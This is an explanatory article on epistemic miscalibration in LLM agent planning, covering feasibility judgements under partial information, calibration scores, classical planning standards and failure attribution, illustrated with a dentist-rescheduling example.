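# Epistemic miscalibration in LLM agent planning: judging whether a plan can work from partial information

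## How an LLM agent plans with incomplete information

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly runs such a model and carries out some of what it writes, such as a web search, a database query or a booking. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) traces the usual design to an early method called ReAct, in which the model reads a growing text log of past actions and observations each time it runs and produces the next action.

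An LLM agent often has to choose a plan before it has the facts that determine whether the plan can work. Epistemic miscalibration in planning means that the agent is more confident in the plan than its information justifies. The agent can then carry out every step correctly and still miss the goal.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist appointment from Thursday to Friday afternoon. The agent can read the user's calendar, and it can search, book and cancel appointments on the clinic's website. The clinic closes at noon on Fridays, but this information isn't in the request or the calendar.

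Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution*, set out the loop for systems made of several LLM agents, but it fits a single agent just as well. At step $t$ there is an information context $I^{(t)}$: the user's request, the evidence gathered so far and the history of the interaction. From this context the planning agent (the LLM, or the part of a larger system, that chooses the next move) produces a plan $\pi^{(t)} = (g^{(t)}, a^{(t)})$, where $g^{(t)}$ is an intermediate goal and $a^{(t)}$ is an action meant to reach it. A tool carries out the action and returns a result $e^{(t)}$. An update operation $D$ then folds the result into the context:

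$$I^{(t+1)} = D(I^{(t)}, \pi^{(t)}, e^{(t)})$$

The loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it. In Wang and colleagues' system, a separate agent decides after each round whether there is enough evidence to answer the user, and the loop runs for at most ten rounds. Other systems stop when the agent submits an answer, when the user signals the end, or when the goal condition is met.

In the dentist case, the agent's context initially contains the user's request and the calendar entry. The agent sets the goal of freeing the Thursday slot and cancels the appointment, and the website's confirmation goes into the context. Its next goal is to book Friday afternoon, but its search finds no openings. The user now has no appointment, even though both tool calls were valid and both results were true.

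The agent made its mistake in the first step. Cancelling Thursday makes sense only if a Friday slot exists, so an agent that proposes to cancel is assuming the slot exists, whether or not it states its confidence as a number. Wang and colleagues write that the planning agent "implicitly affirms" that its plan is feasible. This confidence, stated or implied, is called the agent's feasibility judgement. In one of their execution traces, the planner decided to get its scientific evidence from a particular page on ScienceDirect, a publisher's website, but the retrieval tool returned nothing usable. The plan assumed that the page would open, and no earlier step had tested this.

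A failed plan does not prove that the agent was overconfident. A web search with a one-in-five chance of finding something can be worth running, and an agent that runs it need not expect success. Cancelling an appointment at similar odds is harder to justify because more is lost if the plan fails. A proposal shows that the agent treated the plan as worth trying, but not how confident it was that the plan would work.

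### Hidden facts and the actions that reveal them

The Friday closing time makes the dentist task partially observable. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) uses the term for tasks whose description omits some facts about the initial state, so that the agent can learn them only by acting. Its test tasks include Coin Collector, a text game in which the model has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. The description names the starting room and the coin's room but omits every connection between rooms. After each action, the model receives a description of its new situation, or an error message if the action was impossible. The model therefore plans in rounds. It reads the task and the full history, including failed attempts, and writes the next steps. The simulator runs these steps until they are finished or one fails, and the model then plans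 again from its current state.

An agent using business software also sees only part of its environment. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) divides that environment into the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, and the state of the system's database, which it sees only in the pieces that tool calls return. The clinic's opening hours are in the database, so the agent sees them only if a tool call returns them.

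Planning theory's standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent keeps an explicit probability for every state the world might be in and revises those probabilities after each observation. Oh and colleagues note that an LLM agent has no explicit belief of this kind, only whatever is implicit in its memory. *Belief-State Engine* argues that LLM agents therefore lack a "sufficient statistic of history", a summary of everything in the past that bears on the next decision, and that no amount of reasoning over raw text will make up for it. That is a strong claim, and the dentist case needs only the weaker one that nothing in a text log forces the agent to register that "Friday afternoon is open" is an assumption.

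An agent can fill such gaps with sensing actions, which change only what it knows about the world. Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, distinguish these from actions that change the world itself. In their example, an agent has to open a high-security door without knowing whether it is locked. Pushing the door opens it if it is unlocked but jams it if it is locked. Flipping the lock switches it between locked and unlocked.

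No fixed sequence of pushes and flips is safe here. Pushing at once jams the door if it is locked, and flipping the lock before pushing jams it if it started out unlocked. More flips only lead back to one of these two cases. A conditional plan ("if the door is unlocked, push; otherwise flip the lock and push") works only if the agent checks the lock first, because otherwise it cannot tell which branch applies.

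Son and Baral represent the situation as a pair $\langle s, \Sigma \rangle$, where $s$ is the actual state of the world and $\Sigma$ is the set of states the agent considers possible. At the start, $\Sigma$ contains two states, locked and unlocked. A world-changing action changes $s$ and each member of $\Sigma$ in the same way, so flipping the lock still leaves the agent with two possibilities. A sensing action does not change $s$ but removes from $\Sigma$ every state that differs from $s$ on the sensed fact, so checking the lock leaves only one state in $\Sigma$.

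An agent moving a dentist appointment from Thursday to Friday can search for Friday slots before it cancels the Thursday one. The search takes one query and leaves the old appointment in place. Oh and colleagues make a similar distinction in an airline booking task. Looking up a reservation, searching for flights and asking the user for a missing detail all gather information, while booking, cancelling and updating a reservation change the database. In Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, a tool can carry a "readOnlyHint" that indicates whether it modifies its environment. The software running the agent can use this label to decide whether to ask for confirmation before a call.

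A single action can both change the agent's state and give it information. In Coin Collector, for example, walking into a new room changes the agent's position and reveals something about the map.

### Calibration and discrimination

Judging whether an agent is too confident requires comparing its confidence with its results. Suppose three agents each state a probability of success for each of ten plans before running them, and six of each agent's plans work.

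The "constant" agent assigns every plan a 0.6 chance of success, which matches the overall success rate but doesn't help it choose among plans. The "inflated" agent assigns 0.9 to the six plans that work and 0.8 to the four that fail. This ranks every working plan above every failing one, but 0.8 is far too high for plans that all fail. The "graded" agent assigns 0.8 to five plans, of which four work, and 0.4 to the other five, of which two work.

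Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. The constant and graded agents are calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. The inflated agent discriminates perfectly, the graded agent partially, and the constant agent not at all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its reports give no indication of which answers are right.

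Three scores put numbers on these properties.

- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise it.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by stated probability and takes, in each bin, the gap between the average stated probability and the share that succeeded. It then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.
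- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn success had a higher stated probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often a bet on the correct prediction having the higher confidence would win, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect ranking.

For the three agents, with a separate bin for each stated value, the scores are:

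| Agent | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Graded | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |

The inflated agent is the dangerous one for planning, because a system that goes ahead whenever the stated probability exceeds one half would run all four of its dead plans. Its AUROC is still perfect, since AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score. An evaluation that reports AUROC alone can therefore miss overconfidence entirely. ECE alone has the opposite weakness, since it does not distinguish the constant agent from the graded one.

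Researchers can apply these scores directly to feasibility judgments. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) elicits a probability that completing a task is warranted, on tasks that include 32 blocked retail tasks and 32 feasible counterparts. AUROC measures how often a feasible task gets a higher probability than a blocked one, while the Brier score and ECE measure how well the probabilities match the tasks' actual feasibility.

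### From one answer to a whole run

Most research on LLM confidence concerns a single question and a single answer. Oh and colleagues argue that these methods assume a static system, in which no new information arrives after the prompt. An agent can go and get more. They write the uncertainty of a run of $T$ turns as

$$U(\mathcal{F}_{\le T}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big]$$

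where $U$ is a measure such as entropy, $\mathcal{F}_{\le T}$ is the run up to turn $T$, $E_0$ is the task specification and $O_0$ the user's opening request. At turn $i$, $A_i$ is the action, $O_i$ is what comes back, and $E_i$ is the state of the environment, log included. Ordinary question answering keeps only one term of this, the uncertainty of the answer given the question.

When uncertainty is measured by entropy, no term is negative, so the sum never falls, even when the agent spends a turn looking up the very fact it was missing. The sum therefore tracks how unpredictable the run has been, not how much remains unknown about whether the goal is reachable. Oh and colleagues sketch a variant that subtracts the information gained when an action consults a tool or the user. In a pilot on $\tau^2$-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they also found that averaging the uncertainty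 of the agent's actions did not reliably separate failed runs from successful ones. In the telecom tasks, late in the run, uncertainty fell more sharply in failed runs than in successful ones. The pilot covered two models with one attempt per task, so it is weak evidence against treating growing certainty as a sign that a run is going well.

Runs also mix several kinds of doubt. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey built on a core of 120 papers, distinguish five sources, all of which could turn up at the dentist's:

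- Ambiguity in the task (aleatoric uncertainty): "afternoon" might or might not include half past five.
- Missing knowledge in the model (epistemic uncertainty): it may have outdated information about the clinic.
- Tools and environment: the website may list slots that have already gone, or show only part of the schedule.
- Accumulation: a date misread early on carries through every later step.
- Other agents: a second agent reports that Friday is fine, and the planner inherits the claim without the doubt behind it.

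An agent can resolve ambiguity by asking the user and fill in a missing fact by looking it up, but a single confidence figure does not indicate which of the two is needed.

An agent can be well calibrated at every step of a run and still be miscalibrated about the run as a whole. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which both steps must succeed and a single coin flip decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that says 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated step by step. Multiplying the two numbers gives a 25% chance for the whole task. The true chance is 50% if both steps succeed on heads, but it is zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, so the agent would give a 25% chance to a plan that can never work.

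### Where the term comes from

*When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduced the term "epistemic miscalibration in planning" for a failure that existing repair methods were not designed to find. Those methods mostly detect faults in execution, such as a tool call that returns something invalid. Wang and colleagues focus on runs in which every action works as planned but the plan could not have met the objective. They call the miscalibration latent because a misjudged plan can look coherent and executable and raises no error. They also call it dynamic because new information keeps changing the agent's judgement, which can hide the traces of an earlier mistake and let it happen again. Their definition compares the agent's judgement on partial information with the plan's feasibility on complete information. Their remedy compares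 ratings from agents that hold different information.

In the term "epistemic miscalibration", "epistemic" covers anything the agent has yet to find out, including facts in a database, which Lin and colleagues would class under tools and environment. "Calibration" is used more loosely than in statistics. Wang and colleagues report how often the system reached the right answer, but they give no Brier score or ECE for the planner's feasibility judgements. The similar phrase "epistemic calibration" has an older, different meaning in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), where it refers to a match between how assertive a model's wording is and how reliable the model is. An agent could describe its plan to the dentist's patient in tentative words and still make the planning mistake of cancelling the Thursday appointment first.

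## The gap between judged and actual feasibility

The dentist agent cancels the Thursday appointment before it knows whether a Friday slot exists. Wang and colleagues use two functions to express the gap between whether an agent judges such a plan feasible and whether it actually is.

They write the judgement as $J(\pi^{(t)} \mid I^{(t)})$, the agent's confidence, given its information context at step $t$, that the action in its plan can achieve the plan's current goal. They write actual feasibility as $E(\pi^{(t)} \mid \phi)$, which indicates whether $\phi$, all the facts of the task, seen or unseen, would justify the plan. The agent is miscalibrated when $J$ and $E$ are misaligned.

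Wang and colleagues leave both functions abstract, without giving $J$ a scale or saying how far it may be from $E$ before the two count as misaligned. To put numbers on the definition, let $J$ be a probability, and let $E$ be 1 if the plan can reach its goal and 0 if it can't. The ratings in their experiments don't measure that probability, because their agents score plans from 1 to 5 on a rubric that mostly rewards coherent reasoning and fully specified tool calls. A precise, well-argued plan to book Friday at three o'clock could score highly even if the clinic closes at noon.

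### What the agent's information supports

Taken literally, the definition makes almost every honest agent miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of clinics like this one have a free slot on any given Friday afternoon, and the agent has nothing else to go on. Its best judgement is 0.70, which is 0.30 away from $E$ if the slot exists and 0.70 away if it doesn't. To match $E$ exactly, the agent would have to guess 0 or 1 and happen to be right.

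The definition needs a third quantity, the probability of feasibility that the agent's information supports:

$$p = P(E = 1 \mid I^{(t)})$$

An agent is overconfident when $J$ is above $p$, whatever $E$ turns out to be. Some of Wang and colleagues' wording fits this definition. They describe the failure as "unwarranted confidence", and in their problem statement they ask for judgements "well-aligned with the information available". This is a better target than alignment with the complete facts, because an agent can hit it without luck.

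Other research on agent confidence estimates quantities closely related to $p$. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains an agent so that its stated confidence at each step tracks the probability that the run will succeed, given the history so far. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) estimates the probability of success from a finished run. However, success can differ from feasibility, because an agent can fail to carry out a feasible plan, or abandon an infeasible one in time and succeed with another.

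A researcher can't determine $p$ from a single case. It has to be estimated from a group of cases in which the agent had equivalent information, and the estimate depends on the group chosen. The figure is 70% for all clinics but might be 50% for clinics with only one dentist. The researcher also has to decide whether to count what the model learned in training, since Wang and colleagues' information context lists only the request, the evidence and the history. If the model learned that many dentists close early on Fridays, 0.70 may be too high. Researchers can calculate $p$ exactly if they build an artificial task and hide the facts at random, but they can only estimate it for a real clinic.

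### Splitting the error

Suppose the information supports 0.70, the agent says 0.95, and the clinic turns out to close at noon on Fridays, so $E = 0$. The agent's error splits into two parts:

$$J - E = (J - p) + (p - E)$$

$$0.95 = 0.25 + 0.70$$

The 0.25 is unwarranted confidence, which the agent could have avoided by judging the same information better. Removing the other 0.70 would have required new information.

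If the clinic had had a slot, the error would have been $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$, which splits into $0.25 - 0.30$. The agent would have been just as overconfident as before, but its judgement would have looked nearly perfect.

Averaging over many such cases removes the luck. The Brier score has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}[(J - E)^2] = (J - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

$$= (0.95 - 0.70)^2 + 0.70 \times 0.30 = 0.0625 + 0.21 = 0.2725$$

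Squaring a single error also produces a cross term, $2(J-p)(p-E)$, but this averages to zero because $E$ equals $p$ on average. The same identity applies to Hathidara's training reward. Its expected value is 1 minus the other two terms, so it is highest when the agent reports $p$.

Better calibration reduces the 0.0625 term, which would vanish if the agent's estimate were 0.70 in all these cases. The expected loss would then fall to 0.21, and only new information could lower it further.

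New information helps only if the agent uses it. Suppose half the clinics have several dentists and a 90% chance of a free Friday slot, while the other half have one dentist and a 50% chance. The agent can count the dentists on the clinic's home page, or it can search the schedule and find out whether a Friday slot is free.

| What the agent knows | What it says | Loss from misjudging | Loss from missing information | Total |
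|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 70% average | 0.95 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| Only the 70% average | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Number of dentists | 0.95 | 0.1025 | 0.17 | 0.2725 |
| Number of dentists | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Number of dentists | 0.90 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| The schedule | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that counts the dentists but keeps its estimate at 0.95 scores no better than before. Its loss from missing information falls by 0.04, but its loss from misjudging rises by the same amount because it doesn't lower its estimate for the single-dentist clinics, which it now has reason to doubt.

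An agent that knows the number of dentists and says 0.70 every time is calibrated in the statistical sense, since 70% of its plans work. It is still overconfident about the single-dentist clinics and too cautious about the others, which accounts for the 0.04 loss in the table. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that adjusting the stated numbers afterwards can't recover this loss, because the adjustment uses only the number and not the information behind it. Zhu and Ebert likewise note that statistical correction can make the probabilities in weather forecasts match observed frequencies but can't make the forecasts better at separating wet days from dry ones.

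Hathidara's results show how much an agent's Brier score can improve just from learning its overall success rate. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the untrained agent's average confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to runs that succeeded. Four versions of the training lowered average confidence to between 0.08 and 0.16, and the Brier score from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. An agent that reported a confidence of 0.057 at every step would have scored 0.054. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, and looks elsewhere for evidence that it can tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

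Some papers call the $p(1-p)$ term irreducible. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) divides expected loss into "epistemic loss" and "irreducible loss". The label suits a classifier with fixed inputs, but an agent can search the schedule. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado stress that what is irreducible depends on what the predictor can observe, and they split the term again by asking what someone who knew the full state of the world would predict. If the schedule alone determines whether a slot exists, that person would be certain, and the whole 0.21 comes from missing information. Part of it is due to chance if another patient might take the last slot while the agent is typing.

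The usual way of measuring missing knowledge can hide this. Lin and colleagues explain that the standard formula measures how much different plausible versions of a model disagree. A deployed agent normally runs a single version, so there is no disagreement to measure, and the formula attributes all uncertainty to noise in the task, even where the model lacks a fact. *Position* (2025) goes further and argues that the division into reducible and irreducible uncertainty is unhelpful for developing LLM agents. The division is still useful for planning as long as it is tied to a particular step and to the information the agent has at that step.

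### What one failed plan proves

A well-calibrated agent that gives plans a 0.70 chance of success will still see three in ten fail on average, so a single failure is some evidence of miscalibration but not proof. Suppose an agent gives a plan a 0.95 chance of success and the plan fails. Failure is six times as likely if the true chance of success was 0.70 as if it was 0.95 (0.30 against 0.05), but an evaluator who already believed the agent was well calibrated could reasonably still believe it.

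An evaluator can learn more from many plans than from one. If an agent gives ten unrelated plans a 0.95 chance of success each, and that estimate is warranted, three or more will fail only about 1% of the time. But ten plans that all assume the same clinic is open on Friday will all fail if it is closed, so the evaluator learns little more from them than from one plan.

Success has the same limitation. The agent that says 0.95 when its information supports 0.70 gets away with it seven times in ten.

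### What classical planning asks of a plan

Classical AI planning mostly doesn't involve judging confidence. Its planners keep a belief state, which is a set of possible situations like Son and Baral's. In the strictest versions, a plan counts as a solution only if it reaches the goal from every situation in the set.

A conformant plan does this with a fixed sequence of actions and no observations. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) illustrates it with a bomb hidden in one of two packages. Dunking the right package in a toilet defuses the bomb, but dunking either package may clog the toilet, and the agent can't dunk anything in a clogged toilet until flushing clears it. The agent doesn't know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged at the start, and it must end with the bomb defused and the toilet clear. It can do this without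 ever finding out where the bomb was, by flushing, dunking the first package, flushing, dunking the second package and flushing again.

The agent must also be able to carry out each action in every situation it still considers possible when it acts. Cimatti and Roveri reject plans that don't guarantee this as "reckless", and compare them to repairing an electrical device without being sure that the power is off. By this standard, it is reckless to book a Friday slot that may not exist, or to push Son and Baral's door without checking the lock. Son and Baral's problem has no conformant plan.

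A contingent plan can branch on what the agent observes. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) defines it as a tree whose nodes are actions and whose branches are the possible observations. The plan is a solution if the path through the tree reaches the goal from every possible starting state. In the dentist example, a natural tree starts with a search for Friday slots. If the search finds one, the agent books it and cancels the Thursday appointment. Otherwise, it keeps the Thursday appointment and tells the user.

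This tree solves an easier problem than the one the user posed. The user asked for a Friday afternoon appointment, which no plan can deliver if the clinic is closed. The tree's goal is to move the appointment if possible and otherwise keep it, which is presumably what the user wanted. A classical planner given the original goal would report that no guaranteed plan exists, but an LLM agent has to notice this itself.

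Both standards require certainty, which is often too strict. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (2011) relaxes the conformant version by accepting a plan if its probability of reaching the goal exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Overconfidence then changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the plan's actual probability and the agent's estimate. With a threshold of 0.9, a plan with $p = 0.70$ should fail, but an agent that estimates 0.95 will accept it. With a threshold of 0.6, the plan passes at either probability.

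Guaranteeing that a plan will work also takes a lot of computation. A complete contingent plan can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so many planners plan only the next part and then replan. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes how these online planners assume values for the facts they don't know, plan as though the assumptions were true, and replan when an observation contradicts them. This closely resembles an LLM agent assuming that Friday is open.

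Brafman and Shani's planner uses a guess to choose where to gather information, but not to decide whether a step is safe. One of their test problems is a four-by-four grid with monsters in two unknown squares, where the agent can't see a monster but can smell it from a neighbouring square. The planner picks one of the four possible arrangements and plans as if its future observations will fit it, but continues to track all four. It doesn't step into a square until its observations rule out a monster there. An agent that cancels a Thursday slot because it has assumed a Friday slot is available uses its guess both to choose a plan and to justify acting on it.

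### Feasible without grounds

A plan can also be feasible when the agent has no reason to believe that it is. *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (Moore, 1980) gives the example of a safe whose combination is 11L-22R-33L. Anyone who can work a dial can physically enter those numbers, and doing so opens the safe, so the plan "dial 11L-22R-33L" is feasible even for a stranger who doesn't know the combination. Moore argues that it would be misleading to claim that the stranger can open the safe.

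If the dial has 100 positions and all combinations are equally likely, a stranger who picks this one has a $p$ of one in a million. Suppose he says he is 95% sure, and the safe opens. His judgement is only 0.05 away from $E$, while a sensible stranger who said "one in a million" about the same numbers would be almost a full point away. Comparing $J$ with $E$ therefore favours the stranger with the baseless hunch, even though the sensible one's $J$ equals $p$.

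Logicians who study what agents can achieve separate the two ideas explicitly. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) says an agent has "objective" ability if some strategy works from the actual state of the world, and "subjective" ability if a single strategy works from every state the agent considers possible. The stranger has only objective ability. These terms are close to Wang and colleagues', but subjective ability is much stronger than a confident judgement. The actual state is among those the agent considers possible, so a strategy that works from all of them must work, whereas a $J$ of 0.95 does not guarantee that a plan will work.

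Moore also requires that an agent know which action its plan refers to, a requirement that applies well to LLM agents. The stranger knows that dialling the combination will open the safe, but he doesn't know what to dial. "Book the free Friday slot" reads like an ordinary instruction, but it has the same defect when the agent hasn't seen a free slot. Moore concludes that a planner must check whether it has the information its plan needs, as well as whether the plan is physically possible, and must be able to plan how to get any information it lacks. If the combination is on a piece of paper, the stranger can plan to read the paper and then dial.

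### Why the error is hard to see

The dentist case shows why Wang and colleagues call the miscalibration latent. When the agent cancels the Thursday appointment, software that monitors for failed tool calls detects no error. The mistake becomes visible only if the agent searches for Friday slots in the next step and finds none.

Averages over many runs can reveal overconfidence even when confidence scores barely help identify which runs will fail. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models three sets of hard questions to research on the web and had them state their confidence at each step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs ended with a correct answer. At that point, neither stated confidence nor any of the measures based on token probabilities had a mean AUROC above 0.60, so they were little better than chance at predicting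 which runs would fail. By the final step, stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85, although it still averaged 65%, far above the share of correct answers. These figures concern the final answer rather than the current plan, so they bear only indirectly on Wang and colleagues' claim.

Wang and colleagues also call the miscalibration dynamic. In the dentist case, the search for Friday slots hides the agent's earlier mistake. Once the agent sees that there are no Friday slots, its confidence in the plan rightly drops to nearly zero. Unless it stated a number earlier, its log has no record that it was 95% sure when it cancelled. If it is asked to try another clinic, it may make the same assumption again. In one of Wang and colleagues' traces, the planner repeatedly searched for a complete list of Theranos whistleblowers and their government connections, each time assuming that such a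 list could be found.

An agent that changes its judgement is not necessarily wrong, because $p$ also changes, in this case from 0.70 before the search to 0 afterwards. An evaluator therefore has to compare each judgement with the information the agent had at that step, which means recording the judgement before the action runs. Judging the decision to cancel by what the search later revealed would fault careful and careless agents alike.

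Li and colleagues suggest that early judgements predict a run's outcome so poorly because agents keep switching direction. In one example, the model had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 85% when it found the right man. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Those counts are probably low, because the detector looks for phrases such as "try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found. Before the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with whether the answer was right (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

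This is good evidence that judgements shift during a run. It doesn't show that the shifts hide past miscalibration or make it recur. Wang and colleagues support those claims mainly with individual traces and the gains from their own method.

In web research, an agent can also abandon a search and lose only the time spent. Li and colleagues ran three of the models on command-line tasks, where actions change files and are harder to undo. The models switched direction less often, and their confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. An agent's early confidence may be more informative when actions are harder to undo, as with cancelling an appointment, but the evidence so far comes from three models on 89 tasks.

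## Telling a misjudged plan from a wrong action or reasoning step

The dentist's patient now has no appointment, and someone has to work out why. The agent may have typed the wrong date, misread the schedule, cancelled Thursday without checking Friday, or lost the last Friday slot to another patient. Each cause needs a different fix. Three questions help to separate them:

1. Did the agent carry out its actions as planned, and did the tools return valid results?
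2. Would the plan have reached the goal if the agent had carried it out perfectly?
3. Did the agent's information at the time justify its confidence?

| Diagnosis | Sound execution? | Could the plan work? | Justified by the information? | Dentist example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution error | No | Either | Either | The agent picks a free Friday slot but submits the wrong date. |
| Wrong reasoning step | Yes | Either | No, the agent misread facts it had | The search returns a free slot at three, and the agent concludes that Friday is full. |
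| Misjudged plan | Yes | No | No, the agent lacked a deciding fact | The agent cancels Thursday without looking at Friday, when the clinic is closed. |
| Reasonable bet that lost | Yes | No | Yes | The clinic allows one appointment per patient. The agent sees three free Friday slots and cancels Thursday, but other patients take all three within seconds. |

A run can contain several faults, so finding an execution error shouldn't end the diagnosis. If an agent submits the wrong date to a clinic that is closed, it has made an execution error, but the run would have failed with the right date too.

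*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, so a clean log doesn't prove that execution was sound. For example, a website can return a well-formed response that lists a taken slot as available. Conversely, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a broken dependency, a permission mismatch or a malformed task can make a correct action look defective.

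The evaluator has to judge whether the plan could work against the user's goal. Wang and colleagues define feasibility by whether an action can reach the current step's goal. Cancelling the Thursday appointment does free the Thursday slot, so the agent made no mistake by that standard. The evaluator also has to ask what else must be true for the step to help the user. In this case, a Friday slot must exist.

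The question about confidence is whether $J$, the agent's judgement, matches $p$, the probability its information supported before the action ran. Few agents state a number, so the evaluator usually has to infer $J$ from what the agent put at risk. Cancelling an appointment implies high confidence unless the agent didn't care about losing the appointment, which behaviour alone can't rule out.

A wrong reasoning step can also produce overconfidence. Suppose the agent reads that the clinic closes at noon and still cancels Thursday to book Friday at three. Its $J$ is far above $p$, which is zero, even though it had the fact it needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has a category for such errors, in which the model "decided wrongly from adequate evidence". This case is worth separating from one where the agent never saw the opening hours, because looking them up would help only in the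 second case.

### Two traces from Wang and colleagues

The Theranos and ScienceDirect runs both come from Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several steps of inference. In the run about Theranos, a failed blood-testing company, the planner searched repeatedly for a complete list of whistleblowers and their government connections. Every search returned results, so nothing suggests an execution error, but none produced an authoritative list. Perfect execution would hardly have helped, because some whistleblowers may never have come forward publicly and nobody could confirm that a list was complete.

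The planner's confidence in the first search was reasonable. The search took about 80 seconds, the average for a Google search in this system, and a good list would have settled the matter at once. But each unsuccessful search made success less likely, and the planner kept the same goal, so the later searches were misjudged plans.

The system eventually narrowed its goal to confirmed whistleblowers, such as Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, used sources such as Wikipedia, and completed the task. The task had been feasible all along except for the demand for a complete list.

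In the ScienceDirect run, the executor got back "no usable content" from the page the planner had chosen. Wang and colleagues treat this as a case where the planner overestimated its retrieval tool. However, in their introduction they count invalid tool returns as execution faults, and an empty page could well be one. The plan was infeasible if the page was behind a paywall or the tool can't read this publisher's pages at all. But if the site blocked or dropped a single request, the plan was fine and a second request might have worked. Fetching the page again, and then trying other pages from the same publisher, would help distinguish these cases.

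Even if the page was unreadable, trying it may have been reasonable. Reading a page takes this system about five seconds, and the failure was visible immediately. Unlike the cancelled appointment, the failed request took away nothing the agent needed later. The more serious mistake would be to assume, again without checking, that another source will work. Wang and colleagues' system tries to prevent this by adding a note to the planner's memory that it should not assume alternatives are equally viable "without validation".

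Wang and colleagues don't report a confidence figure for either run, so the judgments about the planner's confidence are based on its actions. The Theranos run is the better example of the failure they describe because the planner had several chances to lower its estimate and didn't.

### When an unchecked assumption is also a wrong action

The diagnosis is less clear when an agent acts without checking a precondition. In Son and Baral's example, a door jams if someone pushes it while it is locked. An agent that pushes the locked door has taken a wrong action, because pushing requires the door to be unlocked. If the agent never checked the lock, it has also acted on an unjustified assumption, so both diagnoses apply. A formal planning test would record only the precondition violation.

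A lucky agent can misjudge a plan without any of its actions looking wrong. If the door is unlocked, the push opens it and a reviewer of the actions finds no error, even though the agent's assumption was just as unjustified as if the door had been locked.

If the door was locked, the evaluator can rerun the agent from the step before the push, with a line added to its context saying that the door is locked. If the agent now unlocks the door before pushing, it knew how to act but lacked the fact. An agent that still pushes either doesn't understand the action or ignores what it reads, and checking the lock wouldn't have helped it. LLM outputs vary, so the evaluator needs several reruns with the extra line and several without. Because the line also draws attention to the lock, a change in behaviour shows that the agent can use the fact, but not that it would have thought to look for it.

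### What failure attribution looks for

Researchers have mostly automated a different diagnosis. Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent $i$ made at step $t$ and replace it with a correct action. Leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later ones so that they are correct too. If $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the resulting run, the mistake is a "decisive error" when

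$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

This works well for a mistyped date, since correcting the date makes the run succeed, but badly when the user's goal is impossible. If the clinic closes at noon on Fridays, no replacement action at any step gets the user a Friday afternoon appointment. The run has no decisive error, even though cancelling the Thursday appointment was a mistake. An evaluator can fix this by counting "kept the Thursday appointment and told the user" as a success, but must decide to do so before looking for the faulty step.

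The definition also leaves out what the agent could have known. In the Theranos run, replacing the opening search with a search for confirmed whistleblowers might have led straight to the answer. An annotator with hindsight could therefore mark the opening search as the decisive error, even though it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. Because attribution starts from failed runs, it also misses overconfident plans that happened to work.

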